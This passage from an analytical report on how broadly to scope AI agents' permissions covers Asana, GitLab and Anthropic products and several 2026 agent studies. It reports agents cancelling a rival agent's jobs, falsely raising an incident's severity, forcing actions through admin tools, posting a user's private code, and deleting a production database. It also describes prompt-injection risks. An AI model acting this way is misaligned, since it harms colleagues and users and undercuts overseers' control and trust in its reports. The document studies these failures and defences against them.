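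When no one directly asks a Teammate to act, Asana instead uses the access of a person connected to the trigger. If an automation rule triggers the Teammate, it runs with the rule owner's access, unless someone specified otherwise when creating the rule. If a form triggers the Teammate, it runs with the form creator's access. The creator can choose to use the submitter's access if the form requires a login.

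When an automation runs on one person's permissions, those permissions can change after it is set up. Some Asana rules used to keep running after their owners had lost access to the projects involved. Asana planned to end this in August 2026 by checking the owner's permissions each time a rule runs. This prevents rules from using access their owners no longer have, but it also means that a change to someone's account can stop work. In a forum thread, *August 2026 Update/Rule Owner Permissions*, a customer's administrator complains that several rules failed or only partly ran after the update, with no notification. This single report doesn't establish how common the problem was.

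The both-must-allow rule loses most of its value when the user is an administrator. The administrator's U contains everything, so U ∩ A is A, and the agent's own grants are the only limit. An agent that acts as the user is riskier still, since it gets all five resources, including the salary file. If the administrator asks it to summarise a web page, an attacker who has planted instructions there can direct an agent with the administrator's full access. An agent with its own permissions can at least be denied the salary file, whoever is asking.

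Stand-ins can make administrators' access apply much more often than people expect. The administrator in the Asana thread had created all of the company's rules, across several projects. If rules like these trigger a Teammate and nobody changes the default, the Teammate runs with that administrator's permissions every time, even when a junior employee's routine task update set off the rule. The bound then provides little protection unless the Teammate's own access is narrow.

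## Permission and assignment: whether agents keep to the work they were given

An agent can usually do more than anyone has asked of it, whichever rule decides whose permissions apply. An administrator might give an agent permission to restart any service in the company, and a team might then ask it to look after one. The target system will accept a valid request to restart any of them, so whether the agent keeps to its assigned service depends on how it behaves.

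Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, defines the problem using two sets of actions: P, those the system permits, and D, the subset of P that the agent's instructions assign to it. A violation is an action that changes something and is in P but not in D. Kanchi's example is an engineer with production access who restarts another team's service unasked. Access controls did not prevent the restart, but it is still an incident, normally called an unauthorised change.

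A wider grant makes P larger and leaves D as it was. Take the company from earlier, with 20 projects of six storage buckets each, and suppose somebody asks an agent to tidy one bucket. If the agent has its role on that project alone, it could delete files in five buckets that are not its concern. If it has the role on the organisation, it could do so in 119. Project scope therefore shrinks the gap between permission and assignment without closing it. (Kanchi counts only changes. An agent that merely read the salary files would commit no violation in this sense, though the company would probably object.)

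### Two agents on shared infrastructure

Kanchi built two simulated workplaces to test whether agents stay inside D when the system lets them leave it. In each episode, two copies of the same model work as separate agents. Each receives a written record of which resources are its own but also has permission to act on the other's. Nobody tells them to interfere with each other, and there are no planted instructions. A program counts violations by comparing every logged action with the assignment record, so no model has to judge what an agent intended.

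The first workplace is a platform for releasing software. Two agents share a limited pool of machines, and each has to get its own release through a series of automated jobs before a deadline. An agent can retry its own failed jobs and can also cancel the other agent's jobs, which reduces the other agent's score from 100 to 0.

The second is a security team's incident queue. Each agent must resolve one incident in time and needs an escalation slot to do it. The slot goes to the incident with the highest severity, so an agent can get the slot by lowering the severity of its colleague's incident or removing that incident from the queue.

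Kanchi tested eight models across the two workplaces. The main experiment used the release platform and three models that produced readable reasoning: GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It varied three factors, each with two settings, for a total of eight conditions. Each model went through 52 episodes in every condition.

One factor was the reward. If S is an agent's own score and S′ is the other agent's, the reward is

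R = (1 − λ)S + λ(50 + (S − S′)/2)

An agent's reward depends only on its own result when λ is 0, and only on the difference between its result and the other agent's when λ is 1. Suppose λ is 1 and one agent's release is failing, with a score of 0, while the other's is heading for 100. The first agent's reward will be 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it cancels the other release, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50, even though it has made no progress on its own work.

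The other two factors were whether the list of possible actions shown to the agent included those on the other agent's release, and whether the prompt stated what such an action would gain. The permissions and the tool for cancelling jobs stayed the same throughout, so an agent could commit a violation, which Kanchi calls crossing, even when the list left out those actions.

| Reward | Other agent's resource listed | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
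|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 48 | 52 |

Each figure is the number of episodes with a crossing, out of 52. The first row covers four conditions, none of which had any crossings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed in every episode when the option was listed, there was competition, and the payoff was stated. Under competition, stating the payoff significantly raised the crossing rate for all three models. Competition without a stated payoff had a statistically clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

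The zeros in the first row are striking because the agents had the same power to interfere as in the last row. But they don't prove that agents cross only when shown the option. GLM-5 returned no text in roughly a third of its calls in two of those conditions, so some of its apparent restraint was just missing output. In an earlier, smaller test on the incident queue, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten episodes with the option unlisted.

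The result still matters for organisation-wide agents, because a tool that lists everything a credential covers will show such an agent other teams' resources next to its own, as actions it could take. An engineer might expand that list to make the agent more useful without changing any permissions, and if the agent then used the added resources, no access log would record a denial.

Kanchi set up the release platform so that an agent could gain by going outside its assignment. One agent starts behind, can see that it is losing, and has a single action available that removes its rival's lead. That agent did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes. A simulation shows that a legitimate route to finishing existed, but these models may not have been able to find it. Few companies reward agents for beating each other, and real workplaces have more than two agents. The counts are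 therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would sabotage another agent's work. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because the starting positions, tools and permissions were the same in each.

### The newer models that refused

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 went beyond their assigned work in 0 of 100 episodes. On the incident queue, when the option to do so was listed and its effect stated, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each took it in nine of ten episodes, and the two newer models never did. The newer models sometimes named the option in their reasoning and declined it, although taking it would have been to their advantage.

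The 100 episodes combine two models and several conditions, and the option wasn't listed in 20 of the episodes. Each newer model had only ten episodes in the most tempting condition on the queue. Kanchi calculates that zero crossings in ten episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, and also warns that Opus 5.5 may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

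The models' reasons for refusing are a further cause for caution. About 88% of the refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% cited ownership or scope. A model that refuses to sabotage a colleague because it would be harmful or unfair might still act outside its assignment when the action looks helpful, as restarting another team's service may well have looked to the engineer who did it.

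### Enforcing the assignment

Kanchi then tested two ways of keeping agents within D without changing their permissions. The first was a fixed rule that refused any action on a resource the assignment record didn't give to the caller. The second was a smaller model acting as a judge, which saw the caller, the request and the assignment record, and allowed or denied each action before it ran.

For this test Kanchi rebuilt the incident queue so that both agents could finish on time with two rounds to spare. Any missed deadline was therefore avoidable. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. Both defences stopped every crossing. That was guaranteed for the fixed rule, which refuses exactly what the experiment counts as a violation, so the effect on the other agent's work is more informative. Its avoidable missed deadlines fell from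 15 of 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2 to none under the fixed rule and at most one under the judge. (GLM-5 caused none in any condition.)

The one remaining missed deadline occurred because an agent overstated the severity of its own incident, took the escalation slot and left its colleague waiting. The incident was part of the agent's assignment, so neither defence had a basis for blocking the agent. Such misreports were rare, and the colleague could usually still finish in time. But they show that an agent can harm other people's work from inside D, much as an agent confined to the payments project could ruin the analytics team's reports through a shared database. Preventing this requires checking whether the reported severity is true, which can't be done from an assignment record.

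The judge could also be too strict. In a separate demonstration, it blocked a request that would have helped the other agent, because the request named that agent's incident. Both defences based their decisions on whose resource a request named, without considering what the request would do.

The fixed rule is attractive because it adds no model calls or delay, but it needs an accurate, machine-readable record of who is responsible for what. Kanchi's agents had a clean record that never changed during an episode. In a company where two teams dispute a service, or a colleague hands over work in conversation, the rule would enforce the record even if it were wrong or out of date. Kanchi still prefers the rule to fitting permissions to each task, which the paper describes as unachievable at scale.

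### Choosing a stronger tool than the job needs

An agent can keep to its assigned job and still use far more authority than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 544 simulated scenarios, each with a request, three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the request by itself, so an agent that picks a higher-privilege tool can't have needed it.

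The lower-privilege tools fail the first time an agent calls them, with a temporary error such as a lost connection, but work on the second call. The agent has up to five turns, which is enough to retry a tool or try the other two. The researchers count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before it has tried all the weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Of the models the researchers highlight, Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one case, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool returned an error stating that its gateway was momentarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The agent instead switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual constraints and forced the entry through.

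Failures of this kind account for much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. A company that tests its agent only when everything works would miss most of these cases.

Agents were less inclined to widen their scope than to take other kinds of extra authority, such as using administrator rights or skipping an approval step. Yang and colleagues sort the stronger tools by five types of risk, one of which is affecting more users, resources or systems than the request concerns. Nine of the eleven models chose tools of this type least often. This is mildly reassuring about organisation-wide grants, but DeepSeek V3.2 still chose the wider tool in 22% of the relevant scenarios.

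Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Two small models trained with one such method became much better at refusing harm, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. An instruction to prefer weaker tools and retry before escalating reduced over-privileged choices, though it worked less well once tools began to fail. Training aimed directly at reducing these choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

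All of these scenarios offer a clear choice among interchangeable tools, which real systems rarely do. The requests also didn't forbid the stronger tools, so using one isn't clearly a violation in Kanchi's sense. The finding still bears on how much authority an agent should hold, because it means an agent with spare permissions will sometimes use them for routine work.

### Overstepping on ordinary tasks

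*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines more everyday delegation than Kanchi's study, in which the agents had a rival and a motive. For their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more unauthorised actions that the test environment leaves technically possible. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

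The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent and supply its tools. Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). The rate among completed runs was also 19.1%, so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

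Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. They built the tasks from known failures and put some source of pressure into each, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But the benchmark also misses any overstepping that wasn't specified in advance, which pushes the measured rate down.

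In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as when the permitted route took more steps than the forbidden one, and in 17.6% of runs when an attacker had planted malicious text. A defence that only looks for attacks would therefore miss much of the problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't claim that asking caused the difference. Their simulated user answered whenever an agent asked, whereas a real manager may be unavailable or approve a request without reading it.

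How often an agent oversteps can depend more on the program around the model than on the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted actions outside the request. On the same scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. A person rechecked a sample and found about a quarter of the flagged runs acceptable, so the exact rates are uncertain, but errors on that scale can't explain the gap.

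Telling an agent its limits helps to varying degrees. On 76 matched scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that stated what the user had agreed to raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the full benchmark, Qu and colleagues measured a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for another model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that an explicit rule against changing protected files completely stopped two of three models from doing so, while the third still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. Kanchi's agents all had a written assignment, but many still went beyond it.

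Stated limits can also weaken during a job. *Beyond Automation* (2026) examines sessions in which people and models tested network security together. In one, the model suggested a network outside the agreed scope as a possible next step, and the participant selected it. The model treated the selection as authorisation and continued even after recognising that the network wasn't in the original scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had believed everything they could access was in scope. Anthropic later said it had stated this claim about the models' beliefs too strongly.

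### Whether good behaviour can justify broad permissions

If a model reliably keeps to its assignment, permissions it doesn't need do little harm by themselves, and the company avoids the delays that narrower permissions cause. Evidence from recent models supports this view. OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope to complete it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI now tells customers that they can delegate to Astra with greater confidence in its judgement. The refusals by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also support this view.

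Good behaviour also prevents problems that access controls can't. An agent that exaggerates the severity of its own incident breaks no rule about access to resources, but a more honest agent wouldn't do it.

Kanchi disagrees, arguing that a model's disposition is not a dependable control and that enforcement has to sit below the model. The strongest evidence for this is how much the same model's behaviour changes with its surroundings. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases in OpenAI's evaluation, but in 13.5% to 18.9% of AuthorizationBench runs, depending on the harness. GLM-5 was among the most restrained models in Yang and colleagues' tool-choice test, yet it overstepped in 9 of 10 episodes on Kanchi's incident queue. Lim and Neo compared three models in three scenarios, and each model did worst in a different one. A company could not have relied on any single score to decide which model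 to trust with wide access.

A perfect score can also mislead. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but far from the zero in the evaluation of authorised scope, and OpenAI cautions that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can establish. Even an agent that oversteps in only 0.5% of its tasks will do so about once a day if it completes 200 tasks a day, and 100 test tasks without a violation would not rule out a rate several times higher.

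Kanchi's view is better supported on how wide a grant should be. A company may change its model, harness or prompt wording several times a year, and any of these changes can affect how often an agent leaves its assignment. None of them lets the agent use a permission it doesn't have, unless another credential supplies it. Good behaviour is a sound reason to give an agent more work within its existing scope. If the company wants to widen the scope because of good behaviour, it should at least test the exact combination of model and harness it will deploy, in conditions where tools fail and the agent can see other teams' resources.

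## Why agents with strategic work are given broad scope

Companies also widen an agent's scope when its work is strategic. A strategic agent plans, prioritises or coordinates work across several projects. It might rank a department's work for the next quarter, or identify that one team's delay will hold up another team's launch. It can't do this if it can see only one project, so an administrator has a reason to give it organisation-wide scope, which isn't the case for an agent that fixes builds.

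There is little evidence on strategic agents. Vendors describe what their planning agents do, but no one appears to have published a comparison of the same planner with narrow and wide access. Much of the evidence below comes from coding agents and may not apply to strategic ones.

### Planning agents in use

GitLab, a code-hosting company, introduced a planning agent for product and engineering managers in October 2025. According to GitLab's *Feedback issue* (2025) for the beta version, the agent could rank a backlog and identify blocked work, but it was read-only, worked within one project at a time and could not analyse dependencies between projects.

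Its scope then grew in stages. GitLab extended it to groups, which are collections of projects, according to *Duo Planner now available by default*. GitLab's *Planner Agent* records that later versions could create and edit work items and, if a company turned the feature on, query a graph of relationships across projects. GitLab says the graph uses the permissions of the person asking, so the planner has the widest access when a senior manager uses it. GitLab's *Feedback Issue* for the finished version lists users' requests for broader access to code and for the ability to edit a group's wiki.

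Asana reports that teams use its AI Teammates for project management and coordination between departments. A Teammate on a product launch can follow the work from goal-setting onwards and point out what needs attention, so nobody has to compile a status report. It starts with its task and the related goals, dependencies and people, and can then search more widely. Asana's own staff have used Teammates to sequence launches.

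Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with an agent in a more managerial position. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run small shops in Anthropic's offices, then added another agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers. Seymour managed only one small business, so the experiment is better evidence about supervision than about planning across a company.

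Block, a payments company, has a much more ambitious plan (Fortune, 2026). In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha propose a continuously updated "world model" of the company that would track what each team is building, what is blocked and where resources are going, replacing the managers who now pass this information up and down. They write that Block is in the early stages of the change, so their essay is better evidence of what some executives want than of what works.

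### The argument from information

People who favour giving a strategic agent broad scope usually argue that good plans combine material from several projects, that nobody knows beforehand which material will matter, and that each request for access takes time. If all three claims are true, an agent that has to request access to each project separately will plan slowly or badly, and it would do better with access to all of them from the start.

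A plan may need material from several projects. A launch date, for example, may depend on a design document in one project, a staffing gap in another and a customer's deadline in a third. Anthropic says that in its internal use, Claude Tag's value "compounds" with access, because Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a database query into one answer. This could happen because n sources form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from four sources to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28. Most pairs will be useless, so the count doesn't show that value grows this fast.

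Anthropic adds that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it broad access at first and reduce it later. It gives no figures for this, and it has a commercial interest because it sells Claude. Enthusiasm may also explain the pattern, since a team keen on Claude will probably both give it more access and find more uses for it.

The same post recommends a cautious rollout, in which a company gives Claude a basic set of tools in a few channels, checks the records of what it did, and adds more access "one deliberate grant at a time". This seems to conflict with generous access from the start, unless "generous" refers to the number of tools Claude can use in those few channels. On that reading, Anthropic isn't recommending that a company begin with organisation-wide access.

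GitLab's *Orbit + DAP Integration Epic* similarly reports, again without figures, that in early testing its cross-project graph reduced tool calls and gave agents better answers. But GitLab also warns that the planner's answers may get worse when a request involves many work items.

The premise that nobody knows in advance what will matter is strongest for questions about dependencies. One of GitLab's suggested prompts is for finding work items in other projects that a given item might depend on. Nobody could list the projects an agent needs to open for that question without already knowing where the dependencies are. But a company can still exclude whole categories of documents without knowing what the next question will be. Salary files and legal advice, for example, rarely affect a release schedule.

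Requesting access project by project is more likely to cause delays when more people have to agree. Suppose each project's owner has a 95% chance of answering a request within a day, independently of the others. The chance that the planner has all the access it needs after a day is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for five projects, and 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, for 30. But if the owners' grants last, the planner has to wait only once, so the delay is a better argument for read access that doesn't expire than for organisation-wide read access.

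None of these premises involves changing anything. An agent that discovers that one project depends on another can account for this in its plan without editing either project, so the argument supports broad read access, and write access needs a separate justification. Even Dorsey and Botha, who want AI to take over coordination, reserve ethical decisions, novel situations and high-stakes moments for people.

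Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has an agent called River that can read the company's code, query its data warehouse and look at records from production systems, but proposes code changes as pull requests. In one 30-day period, River ran 59,918 sessions, and Shopify merged 3,536 pull requests that River had co-written. River isn't a strategic agent, but its use suggests that an agent can be very useful when it can read widely but only propose changes. Shopify doesn't say how many of the pull requests a person checked before merging them.

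### The risk in reading everything

Broad read access is a serious risk even if the agent can't edit anything. Parkinson and colleagues highlight the danger of combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A planner that reads every project has access to private data and almost certainly to untrusted content, because bug reports and customer emails come from outsiders. An attacker then needs only an outlet, such as a public comment or a web address the planner can open. A company that lets a planner read widely therefore has to strictly limit where the planner can send data.

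A planner can also reveal a secret that isn't in any single document. Suppose it can read the travel calendar, the legal team's task list and the finance team's hiring plan. The calendar shows three directors visiting the same small town, the legal team has a new task to review another company's contracts, and finance has frozen hiring in one division. Each fact reveals little by itself, but together they suggest an acquisition. If the planner mentions this in a status report to all staff, it discloses the secret even though it had permission to read every document it opened.

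Access controls that check one document at a time can't prevent this. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. The pair count above also applies here, because each new source gives the planner more combinations that could expose sensitive information. Once people have read that information, the company can't undo the exposure as it often can a bad edit.

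### The argument from coordination

When a launch slips, dependent tasks need new dates and some people need different work in the meantime, which means changing several teams' projects. An agent that can edit only one of those projects leaves the schedule inconsistent until somebody updates the others, and people may act on the wrong dates before then. This is a good reason to give a planner write access across teams. GitLab's planner was read-only in beta, but GitLab intended from the start to add editing.

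Coordination justifies only limited write access, however. To coordinate work, an agent needs permission to change dates, owners and priorities, and perhaps to create tasks, but not to edit code, delete documents or change who belongs to a project.

A planner can also coordinate without any of these permissions by proposing a set of changes for a manager to apply together. Asana's Commenter level can support this, since it lets a Teammate comment on tasks but not edit them. OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* describes approval gates that hold an agent's messages and record updates until a person approves them. Asana's Editor level is an intermediate arrangement that lets a Teammate change tasks freely but requires approval before it deletes a task somebody else created or removes anyone from a project.

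Restricting an agent to proposals limits its authority only if someone can reject them. Suppose a planning agent can read every project and post recommendations on one page, and an engineer then writes a script that applies whatever appears there. The agent still has read-only permission on the projects, but it effectively has write access to every schedule in the company because it can change them by editing the page.

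Ordinary products can carry out commands written in text, without any script. GitLab's planner can't link work items directly, so GitLab suggests asking it to post a comment containing a command such as "/blocks", which creates the link. An administrator who restricts an agent to comments should check what its comments can trigger.

### Delegating to project-scoped agents

A planner could send instructions to agents that each work in one project, instead of sending proposed changes to people. No single agent would then need write access everywhere. How much this helps depends largely on who decides what those agents can access.

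Models are poor at making that decision. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as managers in 41 simulated scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The manager could read only text and could open only some of the files directly, so it had to create subagents to carry out pieces of its work. It chose which tools and files each subagent could use. Every manager had the same pool of subagent models, so differences in the results came from the managers.

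The researchers measured how closely each grant fitted the work:

workspace-permission precision = files the subagent opened / files it had permission to open

None of the 12 models reached 50%. Claude Fable 5 came closest at 49.2%, which means it gave subagents access to about twice as many files as they opened. The weakest model scored 11.7%. The models did better with tools, and under most of them, subagents used 70% to 80% of the tool types they received.

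Xiong and colleagues found no sign that the extra access improved the work. Claude Fable 5 gave the tightest file grants and had the highest completion rate, at 74.4% of rounds. There was no clear pattern among the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave looser grants than DeepSeek V4 Pro and completed more rounds, but that may be because it is more capable.

The measure can slightly overstate over-granting, because a subagent may reasonably need a choice of files and then open only some of them. It can also understate over-granting, because a subagent may open files it didn't need. Training can reduce over-granting. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a smaller model on examples that linked each step of a job to the files and tools it required. The model's file precision on the same benchmark rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and its completion rate from 45.0% to 56.6%.

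A company can avoid most of this problem by having an administrator fix each project agent's grant, so that the planner can't widen it. But the planner can still misuse the access those agents already have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the planner's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. If 30 project agents carry out whatever the planner sends, anyone who controls the planner can change all 30 projects. Anthropic checks the instruction when the planner hands it over, while it can still be compared with what the user asked for.

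An AI manager isn't a dependable check on the agent below it either. In Project Vend, the manager, Seymour Cash, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the revenue completely. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. These were older models, and one shop is a small sample, but a company would be unwise to count a planner's approval as an independent safeguard.

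### The argument from friction

The last argument for broad scope is that permission requests interrupt people without protecting them much. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the coding agent's cautious defaults prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. A planning agent that had to stop for permission each time its work moved into another project would create the same problem.

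Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. This widely repeated figure seems to show that the interruptions achieve little, but by itself it doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a newer figure of 97% and reported results from a more informative experiment.

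Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but the decline during a session suggests that people stop reading the prompts.

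This supports the complaint about prompts, but it doesn't show that the agent should have broader permissions. If people approve dangerous requests without reading them, approvals protect a company less than it expected, so the agent's existing permissions matter more. The company can reduce interruptions by letting the agent work freely within narrow permissions and prompting only for the few actions that would exceed them. An automatic check can also replace some prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, its own checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far.

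Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections will have been about the plan's quality rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people think harder about one substantial proposal than about each of many small requests. This suits strategic agents, which can ask a manager to approve a week's schedule changes as a single plan.

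### Reasons and causes

Some strategic agents have broad scope because it is the product's default, not because somebody weighed these arguments. According to Asana, a new Teammate can see all public tasks and projects in the company by default, just as a new employee can. When a user authorises an integration such as Google Drive for one Teammate, the authorisation covers all of that user's Teammates. These defaults may be sensible, but they give an agent the same access whether it plans launches or tidies a single team's task list.

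Unclear settings can have the same effect, as they did with the hosting company Railway's tokens in an incident described in the next section. Haste and temporary exceptions can also have this effect. Anthropic says many Claude Code users set up blanket permission rules for convenience, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to Asana's documentation, a Teammate would normally need approval to add a task to a project if the task isn't visible to the whole company, but a "temporary" setting currently bypasses the check.

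An agent can itself choose too broad a role. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check blocked it. If it had gone through, a later reviewer might well have assumed that the billing work required an administrator.

The way an agent got its access doesn't necessarily justify keeping it. To check whether the access is justified, a company can ask what planned work would fail without it. If nobody can name any, the arguments from information and coordination don't apply to that grant, even if they apply to strategic agents in general.

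### One planner and thirty projects

Suppose a company wants a planning agent for 30 projects. Each project has a schedule and a folder of documents, making 60 resources in all. The company considers three designs.

In one design, the planner can read and write everything. In another, it can read everything but can only add proposals to a list for managers to accept or reject. In the last, each project has its own agent, which can read and write that project's two resources and sends the planner a weekly summary. The planner uses the 30 summaries to draft an overall plan for managers.

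| | Read and write everywhere | Read everywhere, propose changes | Project agents send summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner can read** | 60 resources | 60 resources | 30 summaries |
| **Planner can change** | 60 resources | Only its list of proposals | Only its draft plan |
| **Planner cannot** | Give teams a say before a change takes effect | Move a date until somebody agrees | Find what the summaries leave out |
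| **An attacker who controls the planner can** | Read and alter everything | Read everything and submit false proposals | Read the summaries and submit a false plan |
| **When somebody creates project 31** | Planner can read and change it at once | Planner can read it at once | Planner learns nothing until the project has an agent |

Suppose project 7 falls three weeks behind. Projects 12 and 23 both depend on it, but project 23's dependency appears only in a design document.

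The planner with full access finds the document and moves all three dates within minutes. If it has misunderstood and the delay affects only an optional feature, three teams are now working to the wrong dates. The planner that makes proposals finds the same document and submits the three changes together. If each team's manager has a 95% chance of answering within a day, as before, the chance that all three answer within a day is about 86%.

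With project agents, the planner may miss that project 23 depends on project 7, because project 23's agent had no particular reason to mention one line in a design document. The planner could ask all 30 agents whether their projects depend on project 7, but it would then be reading information from inside every project, and some answers may include more than the teams meant to share. Requiring each summary to list dependencies in a fixed format would help, as long as the project agents find those dependencies.

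The project agents together can still read and change all 60 resources, but an attacker who plants an instruction in a customer's bug report in project 4 gains access to only two of them. The attacker might also get a misleading summary to the planner, but the planner has no access to the projects and can only pass the mistake on to managers. This protection is weaker if all 30 agents run on the same model, because text that fools one agent will probably fool any other agent that reads it.

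For most companies, the best starting point seems to be letting the planner read across projects and propose changes. This keeps the access that the information argument supports, though changes take longer because a manager must approve them. The company should exclude confidential projects from that access and restrict who can see the list of proposals, since a proposal can reveal what the planner has read. Project agents are the better choice where teams must not learn about each other's work, such as when they serve competing clients. Full write access is hard to justify unless schedules change so often that waiting for a manager does more harm than the occasional wrong change. Even then, the planner needs to edit only the 30 schedules, not the 30 document folders.

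## How broad standing scope enlarges the damage from errors and attacks

An agent with access to 30 projects may make mistakes no more often than an agent with access to one, but its mistakes can do more harm. A wrong action can affect anything the grant covers, and the agent, or anyone who takes control of it, can keep acting until the grant ends.

### Varying width and duration separately

Suppose the company described earlier, which has 20 projects with six storage buckets each, uses an agent on one project for two hours a day. The company can give the agent access to that project or to the whole organisation, and can end the access after each day's work or leave it standing. All numbers in this calculation are invented. A simple measure of exposure is the number of buckets the agent can reach multiplied by the hours per day it can reach them. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar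 measure, authority held over time, which gives more weight to more powerful operations.

| Grant | Exposure per day, in bucket-hours | Average buckets open to a thief who tries a stolen key once, at a random time | Buckets open to a mistake during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, two hours a day | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| One project, standing | 144 | 6 | 6 |
| Whole organisation, two hours a day | 240 | 10 | 120 |
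| Whole organisation, standing | 2,880 | 120 | 120 |

Widening the grant multiplies the exposure by 20, leaving it standing multiplies it by 12, and doing both multiplies it by 240. Exposure isn't the same as expected damage, though, because things don't go wrong evenly around the clock. If access ends with the day's work, a stolen key works for only 2 hours in 24, so a thief who tries it once gets a twelfth as much on average. (A patient thief will get in the next day, unless the company issues a new key each time.)

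Ending the agent's access every evening makes no difference to its own mistakes, because they happen while it is working, when it has access under either arrangement. The same is true of planted instructions, which the agent reads while working. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their scheme limits exposure rather than harm, since a disclosure can take seconds.

Mistakes and attacks also differ in what they hit. Suppose losing a bucket costs the company €1,000, except for one in another project that holds the customer database and would cost €1 million. An agent confined to its own project can do at most €6,000 of damage. If an organisation-wide agent deletes one bucket at random, the average loss is €9,325, compared with €1,000 for the confined agent. An attacker who controls the organisation-wide agent can delete everything, which would cost €1,119,000. The €9,325 average is probably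 too high because real mistakes usually fall close to the agent's work, but an attacker will look for the most valuable target, so broad scope adds most to the damage from attacks.

Broad scope can also make an attack more likely. If each of 20 projects independently has a 1% chance of containing planted instructions, an agent that reads all of them has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of encountering such instructions, compared with 1% for an agent that reads only one.

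### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database.

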